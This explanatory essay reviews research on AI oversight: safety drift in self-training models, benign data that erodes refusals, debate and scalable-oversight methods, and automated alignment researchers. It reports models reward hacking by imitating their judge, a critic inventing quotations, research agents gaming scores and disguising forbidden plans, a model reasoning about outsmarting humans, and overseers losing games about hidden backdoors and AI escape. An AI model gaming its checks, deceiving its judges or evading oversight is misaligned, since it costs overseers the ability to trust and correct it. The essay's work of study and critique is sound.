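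One way to reduce these dangers is to reward only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. Byrnes accepts that this might help, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want from experience. He also quotes Silver himself, who said in a podcast that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research.

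A reader of Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before they can build extremely capable systems, and that they could then use the solutions for safety too. Byrnes replied that developers can fix cheating in today's models with ordinary feedback, much as they teach a model to get the right answer in mathematics. He is concerned about later systems in which reinforcement learning plays a far larger part.

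These objections seem strong against the proposal as a complete plan for very powerful agents, but they are much weaker against using it now. A fitness assistant that can only send messages can't force anyone to exercise, and the user's complaints would probably correct most of its mistakes. Byrnes also states his conclusion more confidently than his evidence allows. He says a powerful agent of this type that seemed kind would almost certainly be pretending, unless someone invents new techniques, but he supports this with reasoning and analogies, not experiments on such an agent.

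He is more hopeful about today's language models, because they inherit much of their behaviour from the people who wrote their training text. With some caveats, he takes a chatbot's apparent kindness at face value. A system that learned everything from its own experience, like the one Silver's new laboratory wants to build, would not have this protection.

### Safety drift in self-training

Experiments on existing models can show whether self-training causes unintended changes in behaviour and whether the training score reflects them, but not whether a future agent would resist correction.

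In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use *misevolution* to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended and harmful ways. They tested models and agents before and after they changed. Some had trained further, while others kept the same parameters but built up a memory of past work or reorganised the steps they used to solve a task.

| What changed | What the test measured | Before | After |
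|---|---|---|---|
| A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained with Absolute Zero | Safe responses to 400 harmful requests | 70.5% | 63.5% |
| The same model | Refusals of 160 requests for malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| A computer-use agent trained on tasks built around its own failures | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| A coding agent that added strategies from past work to its memory | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
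| A coding system that reorganised its own workflow | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The second row means that the model refused 50 of the 160 requests before training and only one afterwards. Shao and colleagues tested four Absolute Zero models, and each got worse on every safety test it took, 14 comparisons in total. When they repeated the training themselves and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. The tasks in Absolute Zero are ordinary programming exercises, and the training data contained nothing openly harmful.

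This result matters for the oversight argument because it occurred even with a verifier as good as Python. Python checked every programming task correctly, but it could not detect that the model was becoming more willing to write malware. A developer can therefore do without human supervision on a task and still need oversight of the model's other behavior.

The change to the workflow shows how a search for higher scores can produce such a shift. The system tried 20 revisions of its workflow and kept the one that did best on programming problems. That version generated three solutions and chose among them. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step tended to select more detailed solutions. Given a request for malware, it might therefore choose a working attack over a harmless simulation.

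The Absolute Zero results warrant caution for two reasons. The models started from base and coding versions of Qwen that had not had the usual assistant training, so they were not especially safe to begin with. And comparing one model before and after training can't show that *self*-training caused the damage, because training on human-selected programming tasks might have done the same. A control trained for the same number of steps on human-selected tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

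*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) addresses the problem of the starting models by using three small models that already followed instructions and refused 96–99% of harmful requests. The models then went through 500 steps of either Absolute Zero or EVOL-RL, another self-improvement method, which trains a model in mathematical reasoning. Refusal rates fell by roughly 15 to 20 percentage points within 200 steps and later settled at about 70–75%. The test used 520 harmful requests that were not part of the training.

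*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* also proposes a remedy. Before training, the team used 1,429 harmful prompts to identify the internal features that contribute most to refusals, which made up less than 2% of all features. During training, a penalty keeps these features close to their original values and leaves the others free to change. Liu and colleagues report that this preserves safety better than adding a reward for safe answers, with little loss of ability.

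If that holds for larger models, a single human decision before training could replace much of the later monitoring. People would still have to choose the harmful prompts and decide that refusals are worth protecting. The penalty would also preserve any mistakes in the original model's refusals, and it is unlikely to catch kinds of harm that the prompts didn't cover.

### Harmless cues and harmful answers

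*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies recursive self-distillation. In self-distillation, a model responds to a request that comes with some extra text, then learns to respond the same way to the request alone. Dromedary learned its 16 principles in a similar way. In the recursive version, the updated model becomes the teacher for the next round.

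The team started with 20 harmful requests that the models refused or answered safely. The extra text was a cue with no harmful meaning, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Neither cue made the original models more likely to help with harmful requests. The team then tested the trained models on 440 other harmful requests.

After training on text it wrote while seeing the cue "Excellent", Qwen3 14B complied with 97% of the requests, up from 31%. Phi-4 14B, a Microsoft model, went from 26% to 94%. Training the models on text they wrote without seeing the cue had a smaller but still large effect. The cue "Do not help with my request" left compliance about the same or lowered it, so repetition alone doesn't explain the rise.

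These figures are close to the worst case, because they come from the point in training when the models did worst on two safety tests combined. But performance in mathematics and instruction following remained intact, so a developer who checked only those skills would have missed the problem. In this setting, the effect was also more severe in larger models, across a range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

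Random harmless requests did not cause the change, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a search that found harmless ones that did. For each request, the search estimated how far one training update would move the model towards the answers of a model that had already become unsafe. Training only on the selected requests raised compliance to as much as 83% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4. Harmless-looking data can therefore make a model unsafe. The result is weak evidence of how often this would happen by accident, because the search was designed to find such data. The same search could help developers filter out risky requests before training.

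### One line of reasoning from Absolute Zero

While Zhao and colleagues were training Llama 3.1 with Absolute Zero, the model wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and say the model occasionally produced worrying reasoning.

The passage is weak evidence of danger. A language model can produce sentences like this because its training text contains science fiction, and Zhao and colleagues don't report that the model acted on any such aim. The passage does show a gap in the method. The reward depended on the answer and its format, so a correct, properly formatted answer would earn the full reward even if the reasoning before it contained a threat.

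*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that self-play could amplify unsafe reasoning over repeated rounds if nothing outside the loop corrects it. This is plausible, since reinforcement makes everything in a successful answer more likely, including the parts that didn't contribute to its success. To test this, researchers would need to count worrying passages throughout a run rather than rely on one quoted example.

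Self-training can also target safety directly. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) builds on work in which one model attacks and another defends, and notes that such contests can make models harder to manipulate. So training on their own outputs doesn't have to make models less safe. Someone has to include safety in the reward, and much seems to depend on whether they do.

### Weaknesses of human review

The studies of safety drift also complicate the case for human oversight, because classifiers and judge models scored most of the answers. People chose the tests, read some examples and decided that a fall in refusals was a problem. A defender of oversight can accept this division of work, but should then admit that much of the inspection doesn't need a person.

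Inspecting every item would be far too slow. Zhao and colleagues trained on batches of 384 items. At one minute each, a reviewer would need 6.4 hours to read one batch and 1,280 hours to read 200 of them. Reading ten items from each of those batches, 2,000 in total, would take about 33 hours. If one item in a thousand had a problem, that sample would have about an 86% chance of including at least one example. If the rate were one in 100,000, the chance would be only 2%. Sampling can therefore find common faults, but finding rare and serious ones requires a targeted search.

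People also disagree with each other, as the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT often did. An overseer who relies on a single reviewer would sometimes make corrections to a model that another reviewer would reverse.

A more serious problem is that people may approve of whatever pleases them. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of conversation between a customer service agent and customers. The agent behaved safely until it granted a customer's unreasonable request for a refund and received a high rating. It then started to associate refunds with good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. The customers' feedback was sincere, but it measured their satisfaction, not the company's interests. The fitness assistant could similarly learn to flatter a user who liked flattery more than exercise.

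A model can become less safe even when the comments used in its training approve of its refusals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced their fixed cue with comments from a simulated user who praised the model's refusals, such as "I appreciate the clear and firm response." After repeated training with these comments as the extra text, compliance with harmful requests rose from 31% to as much as 64%. Friendly human comments inside a training loop are therefore no substitute for testing the resulting model. The result doesn't show that rewarding refusals makes a model less safe, because the praise served as context and not as a score.

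Correction may also be incomplete. Shao and colleagues gave one Absolute Zero model extra safety training after its rate of safe responses had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5%. The training raised the rate to 62.75%, recovering nearly three-quarters of the loss. For the coding agent with a memory, they added a reminder to treat past experience as a reference, not a rule. Refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

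These weaknesses count against relying on unaided human judgement, but not against keeping the power to correct models, because a slow and imperfect check can still stop a bad training run. Some researchers hope to strengthen human judgement with help from other models, for example by having two models debate a question in front of a person.

*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) proposes depending less on outside supervision, because good human feedback is expensive and human supervision sometimes fails. It suggests giving a superintelligence self-reflection and empathy, so that it can tell good from evil and considers human well-being without being told to. This would be valuable if it worked, but an AI system with a mistaken idea of good would use that same idea when it reflected on itself, so people would still want to examine the system before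 trusting it.

### Sutton on control

The oversight argument also relies on the unstated premise that what people want should determine how AI systems behave. Someone who rejects this premise could accept all of the argument's claims about errors and still deny that people need to stay in control.

Sutton has questioned the fear behind the demand for control. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he pointed out that the AI systems people worry about "don't even exist yet". He asked whether the threat is a property of those systems or something people project onto an unfamiliar "other" that they assume will be terrible and refuse to cooperate.

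Byrnes answers that people can reason about a system before it exists, as Silver and Sutton do throughout their paper. He also argues that cooperation depends on motives. Europeans who arrived in the Americas could have gained from peaceful trade, but many found they could gain more by killing or enslaving the people there and taking what they had. By contrast, working adults could take everything from their elderly parents but don't, because they care about them. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to work on what AI systems will care about, rather than assume the systems will be friendly.

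According to Byrnes, Sutton seems to think the only alternative to building superintelligence as fast as possible is a permanent worldwide dictatorship to prevent it. Byrnes also reports that Sutton denies hoping for human extinction. If Byrnes has understood him correctly, Sutton objects mainly to suppressing AI by force, and a person could share that objection while still wanting to inspect a training run and stop it. Sutton's question is a fair warning against prejudice, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation. His own proposal with Silver also depends on people being able to signal that something is wrong.

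### Improving AI together with people

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, take a position between self-improvement without people and oversight from outside. Both work at Meta, and Weston is one of the researchers behind "Self-Rewarding Language Models". They expect AI to eventually surpass people at every task, but think it is a mistake to try to remove people from AI research as quickly as possible.

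They propose *co-improvement*, in which developers build AI systems specifically to do research with people. A person and a model would work together to choose a problem, design a benchmark for it, plan and run experiments, study the failures, and develop values and constitutions. Developers would measure how well models collaborate on research and train them to do it better, much as they have done for coding.

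Weston and Foerster argue that people and models doing AI research together would be faster as well as safer. Major advances in AI have usually needed both a new method and new data. Image recognition, for example, needed the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures and the AlexNet network. People took years to find these combinations and hit many dead ends. Because models still have different strengths from people, the two together should find the next advance sooner. Weston and Foerster also think it would be safer because people who take part in every step have more chances to steer. A system told to "solve AI" on its own might leave human needs out of the goal.

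Weston and Foerster prefer to have people involved in the research itself. They contrast this with the view of Silver and Sutton, who expect AI systems to design and conduct scientific experiments on their own, with fewer chances for people to intervene. Silver and Sutton think the time that real experiments take offers some protection, since nobody can complete a drug trial overnight.

The safety half of their case seems reasonable, since someone who helped design an experiment will usually understand it better than someone who reads a report afterwards. But a researcher who has worked on an idea for months may be less willing to find fault with it, so a developer would probably still need reviewers who took no part in the research.

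The claim about speed is a prediction that no measurements yet support. Researchers could test it directly by giving the same research problems to people alone, models alone and mixed teams, and comparing the results as the models improve. Weston and Foerster also say that jailbreaks work today because models are not capable enough to recognise them, so greater capability should help. But in the older chat models that Ren and colleagues studied, greater capability correlated with slightly worse resistance to jailbreaks.

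Weston and Foerster's goals for co-improvement are also in some tension. They expect a successful project to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, but they want people to remain a necessary part of all decision-making. While people still contribute something that models lack, a developer who cares only about speed has a reason to keep them involved. If models no longer need that help, that reason disappears, and only the oversight argument would remain.

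## Oversight that grows with computation

The number of answers a person can judge in an hour stays about the same from year to year, while models produce more answers that are harder to judge. Anyone who accepts both Sutton's account of AI history and the need for oversight therefore has to explain how oversight could keep up. One approach is to apply the Bitter Lesson to safety by developing methods that improve as developers use more computation.

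That condition alone is too weak. Training against a learned reward model also benefits from more computation at first, but eventually reward hacking makes the answers worse. A method's ideal limit, the result it would approach with unlimited computation, must therefore also be safe. Researchers can describe that limit in theory and test experimentally whether real training comes anywhere near it.

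### Alignment during reinforcement learning

In a 2025 talk, Noam Brown presented Stephen McAleer's case for this kind of method and said where he disagreed (Brown (2025), *High-Compute Alignment & Control*). Reasoning models go through far more reinforcement learning than earlier chatbots, which McAleer thinks makes them more goal-directed and harder to align.

McAleer rejects two solutions that need little computation. A developer could add a short alignment stage at the end of training, but a capable model might learn to tell the alignment exercises from real work and behave well only in the exercises. A developer could also have a smaller, more trustworthy model watch the larger one, but McAleer expects the larger model to outsmart it eventually. He concludes that developers have to align the model during large-scale reinforcement learning, with techniques that get stronger as the training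 grows.

His main proposal is to train a grader against an opponent. A generator G looks for behaviour that cheats but fools the grader D, and D learns from its mistakes. The training aims for

min over D, max over G, of the rate at which D misjudges what G produces.

More computation lets G find more tricks, which makes D harder to fool. The developer then uses D to reward agents during training and to monitor them afterwards.

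Brown thinks reinforcement learning amplifies familiar problems such as reward hacking, and he doubts that it creates a fundamentally new one. He also thinks a weaker model may be able to monitor a stronger one, because monitoring is the easier task. If he is right, developers may need much less computation for oversight than McAleer expects. The Sudoku experiments described earlier are a reason for caution, though, because one model could not usefully check puzzles that are easy to check in principle.

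The proposal also needs ground truth, a known right answer that shows whether G really fooled D. Brown points out that the grader might become very reliable where such answers exist and remain unreliable elsewhere. People would no longer have to grade most behaviour, but they would still have to supply cases with known answers and decide what counts as cheating. The grader's later verdicts would all depend on how well it generalises from those cases.

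### Debate in theory

Debate is a training method meant to work without known answers. In the version Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker model, and training rewards the model that convinces the judge.

Suppose one model, Alice, claims that a train leaving at 14:40 on a 95-minute journey arrives at 16:35. She writes out her working: 95 minutes is 60 plus 35, an hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and 35 minutes after that is 16:35. Her opponent, Bob, disputes the last step. The judge has to check only that step, which saves the judge more work when the calculation is longer.

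Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much a judge must read. Take a calculation made of s simple operations on bits (zeros and ones). Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that she got wrong. The judge reads Bob's message, which takes log₂ s bits, then reads Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs. The total is at most

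log₂ s + 3 bits.

In a debate about a calculation of about a million operations, the judge needs to read 23 bits, and doubling the length of the calculation adds only one more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge needs only logarithmically many bits for every problem that an efficient debate can decide.

This is close to what a follower of Sutton would want from oversight, because the models' work can grow enormously while the human contribution barely grows. But the proof assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who checks the disputed step correctly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) explicitly represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns 0 or 1 for any question, and aims to ask it as few questions as possible. The mathematics reduces the number of questions but takes the answers as given. If the outcome depends on one human answer, a mistake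 in that answer decides the debate.

A dishonest debater can also exploit its opponent's limited ability by splitting an easy question into claims so hard that the honest debater can't find the false one, even if both know that one is false. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it arose naturally in earlier experiments. In their remedy, Alice breaks the problem into claims and Bob gives each claim a probability. Alice must then pick a probability she says is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither can locate a flaw, Bob wins, so Alice gains nothing by hiding one.

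The drawback is that this kind of debate rejects some correct arguments. Suppose an argument needs 20 independent claims to be true. If each claim has a 99% probability of being true, the whole argument has an 82% probability, but if each has 95%, the whole has only 36%. Alice can't rely on winning with an argument this sensitive to small changes, so she needs a sturdier one, and for some problems she may not find one. A guarantee about the ideal limit depends on defining this sturdiness correctly. An earlier version of the paper defined it wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect, and three of the coauthors found and fixed the error.

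### Debate in front of real judges

Experiments with people give debate modest support. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 participants in total, on little-known scientific and technological developments. In the basic experiment, each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer and the participant could question it, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

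Guessing would give 50%, so 57.6% accuracy is still a weak basis for supervision. The debate group also started below 50%, so part of its rise may be a return towards chance. When the final question was about a related subject instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Accuracy rose more with a weighted vote among several judges, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

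Debate may also protect people from being talked out of correct beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on claims about COVID-19. People who held mainstream views switched from a right judgement to a wrong one in 8.6% of cases after a debate and 22.9% after a consultancy.

The results are less consistent when a weaker model replaces the person. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. Debate helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and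 the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. With debate, the judges in these pairs accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. This is evidence against the idea that longer debates alone make a judge's verdicts more reliable. The format of the exchange may matter more than its length. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two models work through their disagreement together instead of competing. Compared with debate, this raised the accuracy of the weakest judges by 6.3% on average but lowered the accuracy of two stronger groups by 3.7% and 2.8%.

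### Training with a critic

Debate might still be more useful for training than for settling single questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with rewards from a smaller, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the baseline, the judge read each solution without a critique. In the debate version, the model in training also played a critic that argued against the solution. If the solver received a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. They used the reference answers only to measure the results, not for training.

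The baseline shows why the ideal limit matters. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the solver learned to insert remarks that imitated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy did not collapse. At their best, the two models scored 72.6% and 74.7%, and a model trained on the true answers scored 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered

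(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%,

of the gap. The stability is probably worth more than the two extra points, since a developer without reference answers can't tell when to stop training.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, extending the debate with a rebuttal from the solver restored much of the lost reliability. But the debaters also behaved worse with the weaker judge, and the critic invented quotations from the solution it was criticizing.

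Debate also needed a hand-designed rule. Without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they expect judge hacking by default without some such restriction. This human prior may hinder debate as problems become harder, since a critic can't always explain a subtle error in 150 words. People no longer grade the solutions in this method, but they choose the judge, write its instructions and adjust the rules until neither side can win by cheating. The result may also not extend from mathematics, which has definite answers, to questions about values.

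### Overseers that fall further behind

Even a method that works today could fail as the gap between overseer and model grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with four games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. They rated the players in Elo points, as the AlphaGo team did. If the overseer has a rating of E_G in a game and its opponent has E_H, the overseer wins with probability

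p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

With equal ratings, it wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins about 9% of the time.

A developer might bridge a large capability gap in steps. People would trust a weak model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee a stronger one still. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the final model's general capability is 400 points higher than the first overseer's, and the rules give overseers a 400-point advantage. A single step then succeeds half the time. With two steps, the overseer has a net advantage of 200 points at each step and wins 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 58% of the time. With four steps, the overseer wins 85% of the time at each step, but the chain succeeds only 52% of the time.

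Engels and colleagues estimated the success of such chains at a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | Overseer's task | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Find the right answer from two opposing arguments | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

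The rates fall further for stronger systems. Debate did best because more capable judges won more often, while greater capability barely helped the debaters. In the game with hidden code, greater capability helped the attackers more than the overseers. These numbers depend heavily on each game's rules and on the models used, which date from early 2025 or before, and the debate test assumes the two debaters never cooperate against the judge. Even so, a chain that fails half the time would be unacceptable for a dangerous system. People would directly supervise only the first model in the chain, so a mistake there could affect all the others.

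### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Some researchers hope that a strong model will do better than its supervisor's labels. In *weak-to-strong training*, a strong model learns from labels that a weaker model provides. Burns and colleagues introduced the method at OpenAI in 2023, and Jan Leike, who worked there at the time, described the experiments in a talk (Leike (2024), *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*):

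1. Train a small model on half of the data, using correct labels.
2. Have it label the other half, mistakes included.
3. Train a larger model on those labels.
4. Compare the larger model with its small supervisor, and with the same large model trained on correct labels.

The small model, the supervisor, stands in for people, and the large model, the student, stands in for a future system that knows more than they do. If the supervisor scores 60%, and the student scores 70% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 80% when trained on correct labels, the student has recovered half of the 20-point gap.

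On a range of language tasks, students clearly outperformed their supervisors, even when the students were trained with up to 10,000 times as much computation. But on the task Leike cared about most, predicting which answers people prefer, the students did little better than their supervisors. He takes this as some evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback will not scale, because people will one day be the weak supervisors. He adds that people differ from small models, so the experiment is only an analogy.

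The method replaces good labels with worse ones, but people still have to supply those labels or train a model to supply them. It is least useful for preference labels, which are also the hardest to replace with a program.

Leike also describes two attempts to make human supervisors more effective. In one, a model learned to find bugs in code. It missed fewer of the bugs that people had planted, but when people used it to judge programs, their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. In the other, a model learned to write solutions that a small model could check, while an opponent tried to pass off wrong solutions as right. As this training went on, people who had 45 seconds for each school mathematics problem became better at spotting wrong solutions, whereas they became worse with ordinary training for correctness. Training the model to write checkable solutions also meant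 that it solved fewer problems than it could have. This experiment also relied on reference answers.

### Answers that agree with each other

Unsupervised elicitation aims to draw out a model's existing knowledge without labels from a supervisor. It searches for a set of answers that are consistent with each other and trains the model on them. For instance, a model that labels 16:15 as the correct arrival time should label 16:35 as incorrect, and it should give the same answer however someone phrases the question.

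Consistency can rule out contradictions but gives no basis for choosing between two coherent views. For example, a model that always prefers flattering answers is consistent. People therefore still have to decide which of a model's consistent views it should act on.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives an example of how this can work. A small Google model would state a fact correctly when asked neutrally, then contradict it if the user offered a tip for a lie. A human researcher proposed asking the model about 1,000 scientific facts in several phrasings, keeping the facts on which nearly all of its answers agreed, and training it to give the same answers under pressure. The best method from an automated researcher used the same central idea.

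Both versions used some human labels. The researcher's filter also compared the model's answers with stored correct answers, and the automated method used fixed lists of facts such as capital cities. Chen and colleagues also cite a finding that consistency training can strengthen bad tendencies a model already has.

### Automated alignment researchers

In 2024, Leike said the system he most wanted to supervise was an automated alignment researcher. If people could trust such a system, it could help align its successors. He also recognized that this would be difficult because there is usually no answer key for good alignment research.

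Chen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by choosing problems that existing tests can measure. They picked ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks, invented facts and overconfidence, and a small open model that showed each one. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of research, propose a training method, write it up, train the model for about half an hour and receive a score. The agents shared their results and built on one another's methods.

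For each test, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests, which rewards methods that change the behaviour generally. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scores zero overall, while one that closes 30% on all three scores 30%.

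All ten failures became less common. The best method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then applied the selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger, and the improvement remained. It also held in almost all cases in Petri, an automated audit in which one model creates situations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model grades the response.

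The improvements were far from complete. For flattery, the best method closed 26% of the gap. The ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The rule meant to protect general ability did not prevent this because its sample was too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. The original models had at most about 7 billion parameters, so even a model 4.7 times larger was small by current standards.

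### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

This is weak evidence that the agents are better researchers. The people had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. Choosing the highest of so many noisy scores also inflates the winning score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability, but a researcher could perhaps have fixed this after one test run. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.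 The difference in cost is clearer, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person.

They also started each of 30 new runs with one human idea, and these did no better than 30 runs without one. Both groups read the same survey of published research, nearly all of it presumably by people, so this result doesn't show that the agents no longer need human knowledge. On flattery, 98% of the proposed methods followed one published approach. In a run without internet access, removing the survey lowered the best score from 29.4% to 20.7%, though each figure comes from a single run. Rogers's loophole applies here too, since the human knowledge came in through the text the agents read.

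### Who chose the tests

People chose the ten failures and the tests that defined them. Before accepting a test, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's responses. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping this division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

The results depended heavily on the choice of tests. When the agents worked on a single test of prompt injection (hiding instructions in the material a model reads), the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model got worse on the second. Three teams that each worked on one jailbreak test improved on their own test, but their average change on the others was close to zero. An agent with a poor set of tests would have reported success without fixing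 the failure.

The agents also cheated occasionally. Models that reviewed their work flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had trained the same model again, hoping for a higher score by chance. In others, the agent had copied the format of a test into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

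### A model that trains its successor

The same project includes a test closer to what AI companies may do. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received some but not most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used roughly 2,400 examples, and the model trained on them scored 65% for alignment in the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

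Sonnet 5 chose its data using the same audit that produced these scores, so 65% probably overstates how well its solution works. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning, which McAleer would regard as the decisive test. The two models were also close in ability, so the result is weak evidence about the large gaps that Engels and colleagues studied.

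People at Anthropic decided what to measure and which side effects to forbid. Sonnet 5 did most of the work of turning that specification into a finished training set, but it could change only the data and could not propose new training methods.

### Fewer decisions, with more at stake

Automation can make oversight both easier and more necessary. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. In the experiment with automated researchers, spending an hour on each of the 1,601 methods would have taken one person 40 working weeks. The agents' written explanations and the models that checked their code reduced that burden. The definition counts the oversight that actually happens because a company could have such tools and still skip the checks to save money or time.

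Software engineering has the same problem when agents write more code than anyone can review. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that people check the decisions behind the changes instead of each change, because the decisions are short, stable and far fewer. It adds, as an opinion, that people's authority should not shrink as models become more capable. Even if an agent could predict a decision's results better than the engineers, the choice would still belong to the project's owners, because predicting results doesn't settle how much each one matters. Similarly, the cure rates of two drugs don't determine how much weight a patient gives to fatigue.

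Fewer decisions are easier to review, but each one affects much more. In a longer experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring version scored 48, more than twice the eventual winner's 21.6, but it had also become much more likely to refuse harmless requests. The team had anticipated this and set a limit on such refusals before the run began. That limit played a part in 69 of the 73 rejections. Without it, the agents would have delivered a less helpful model with a much better safety score.
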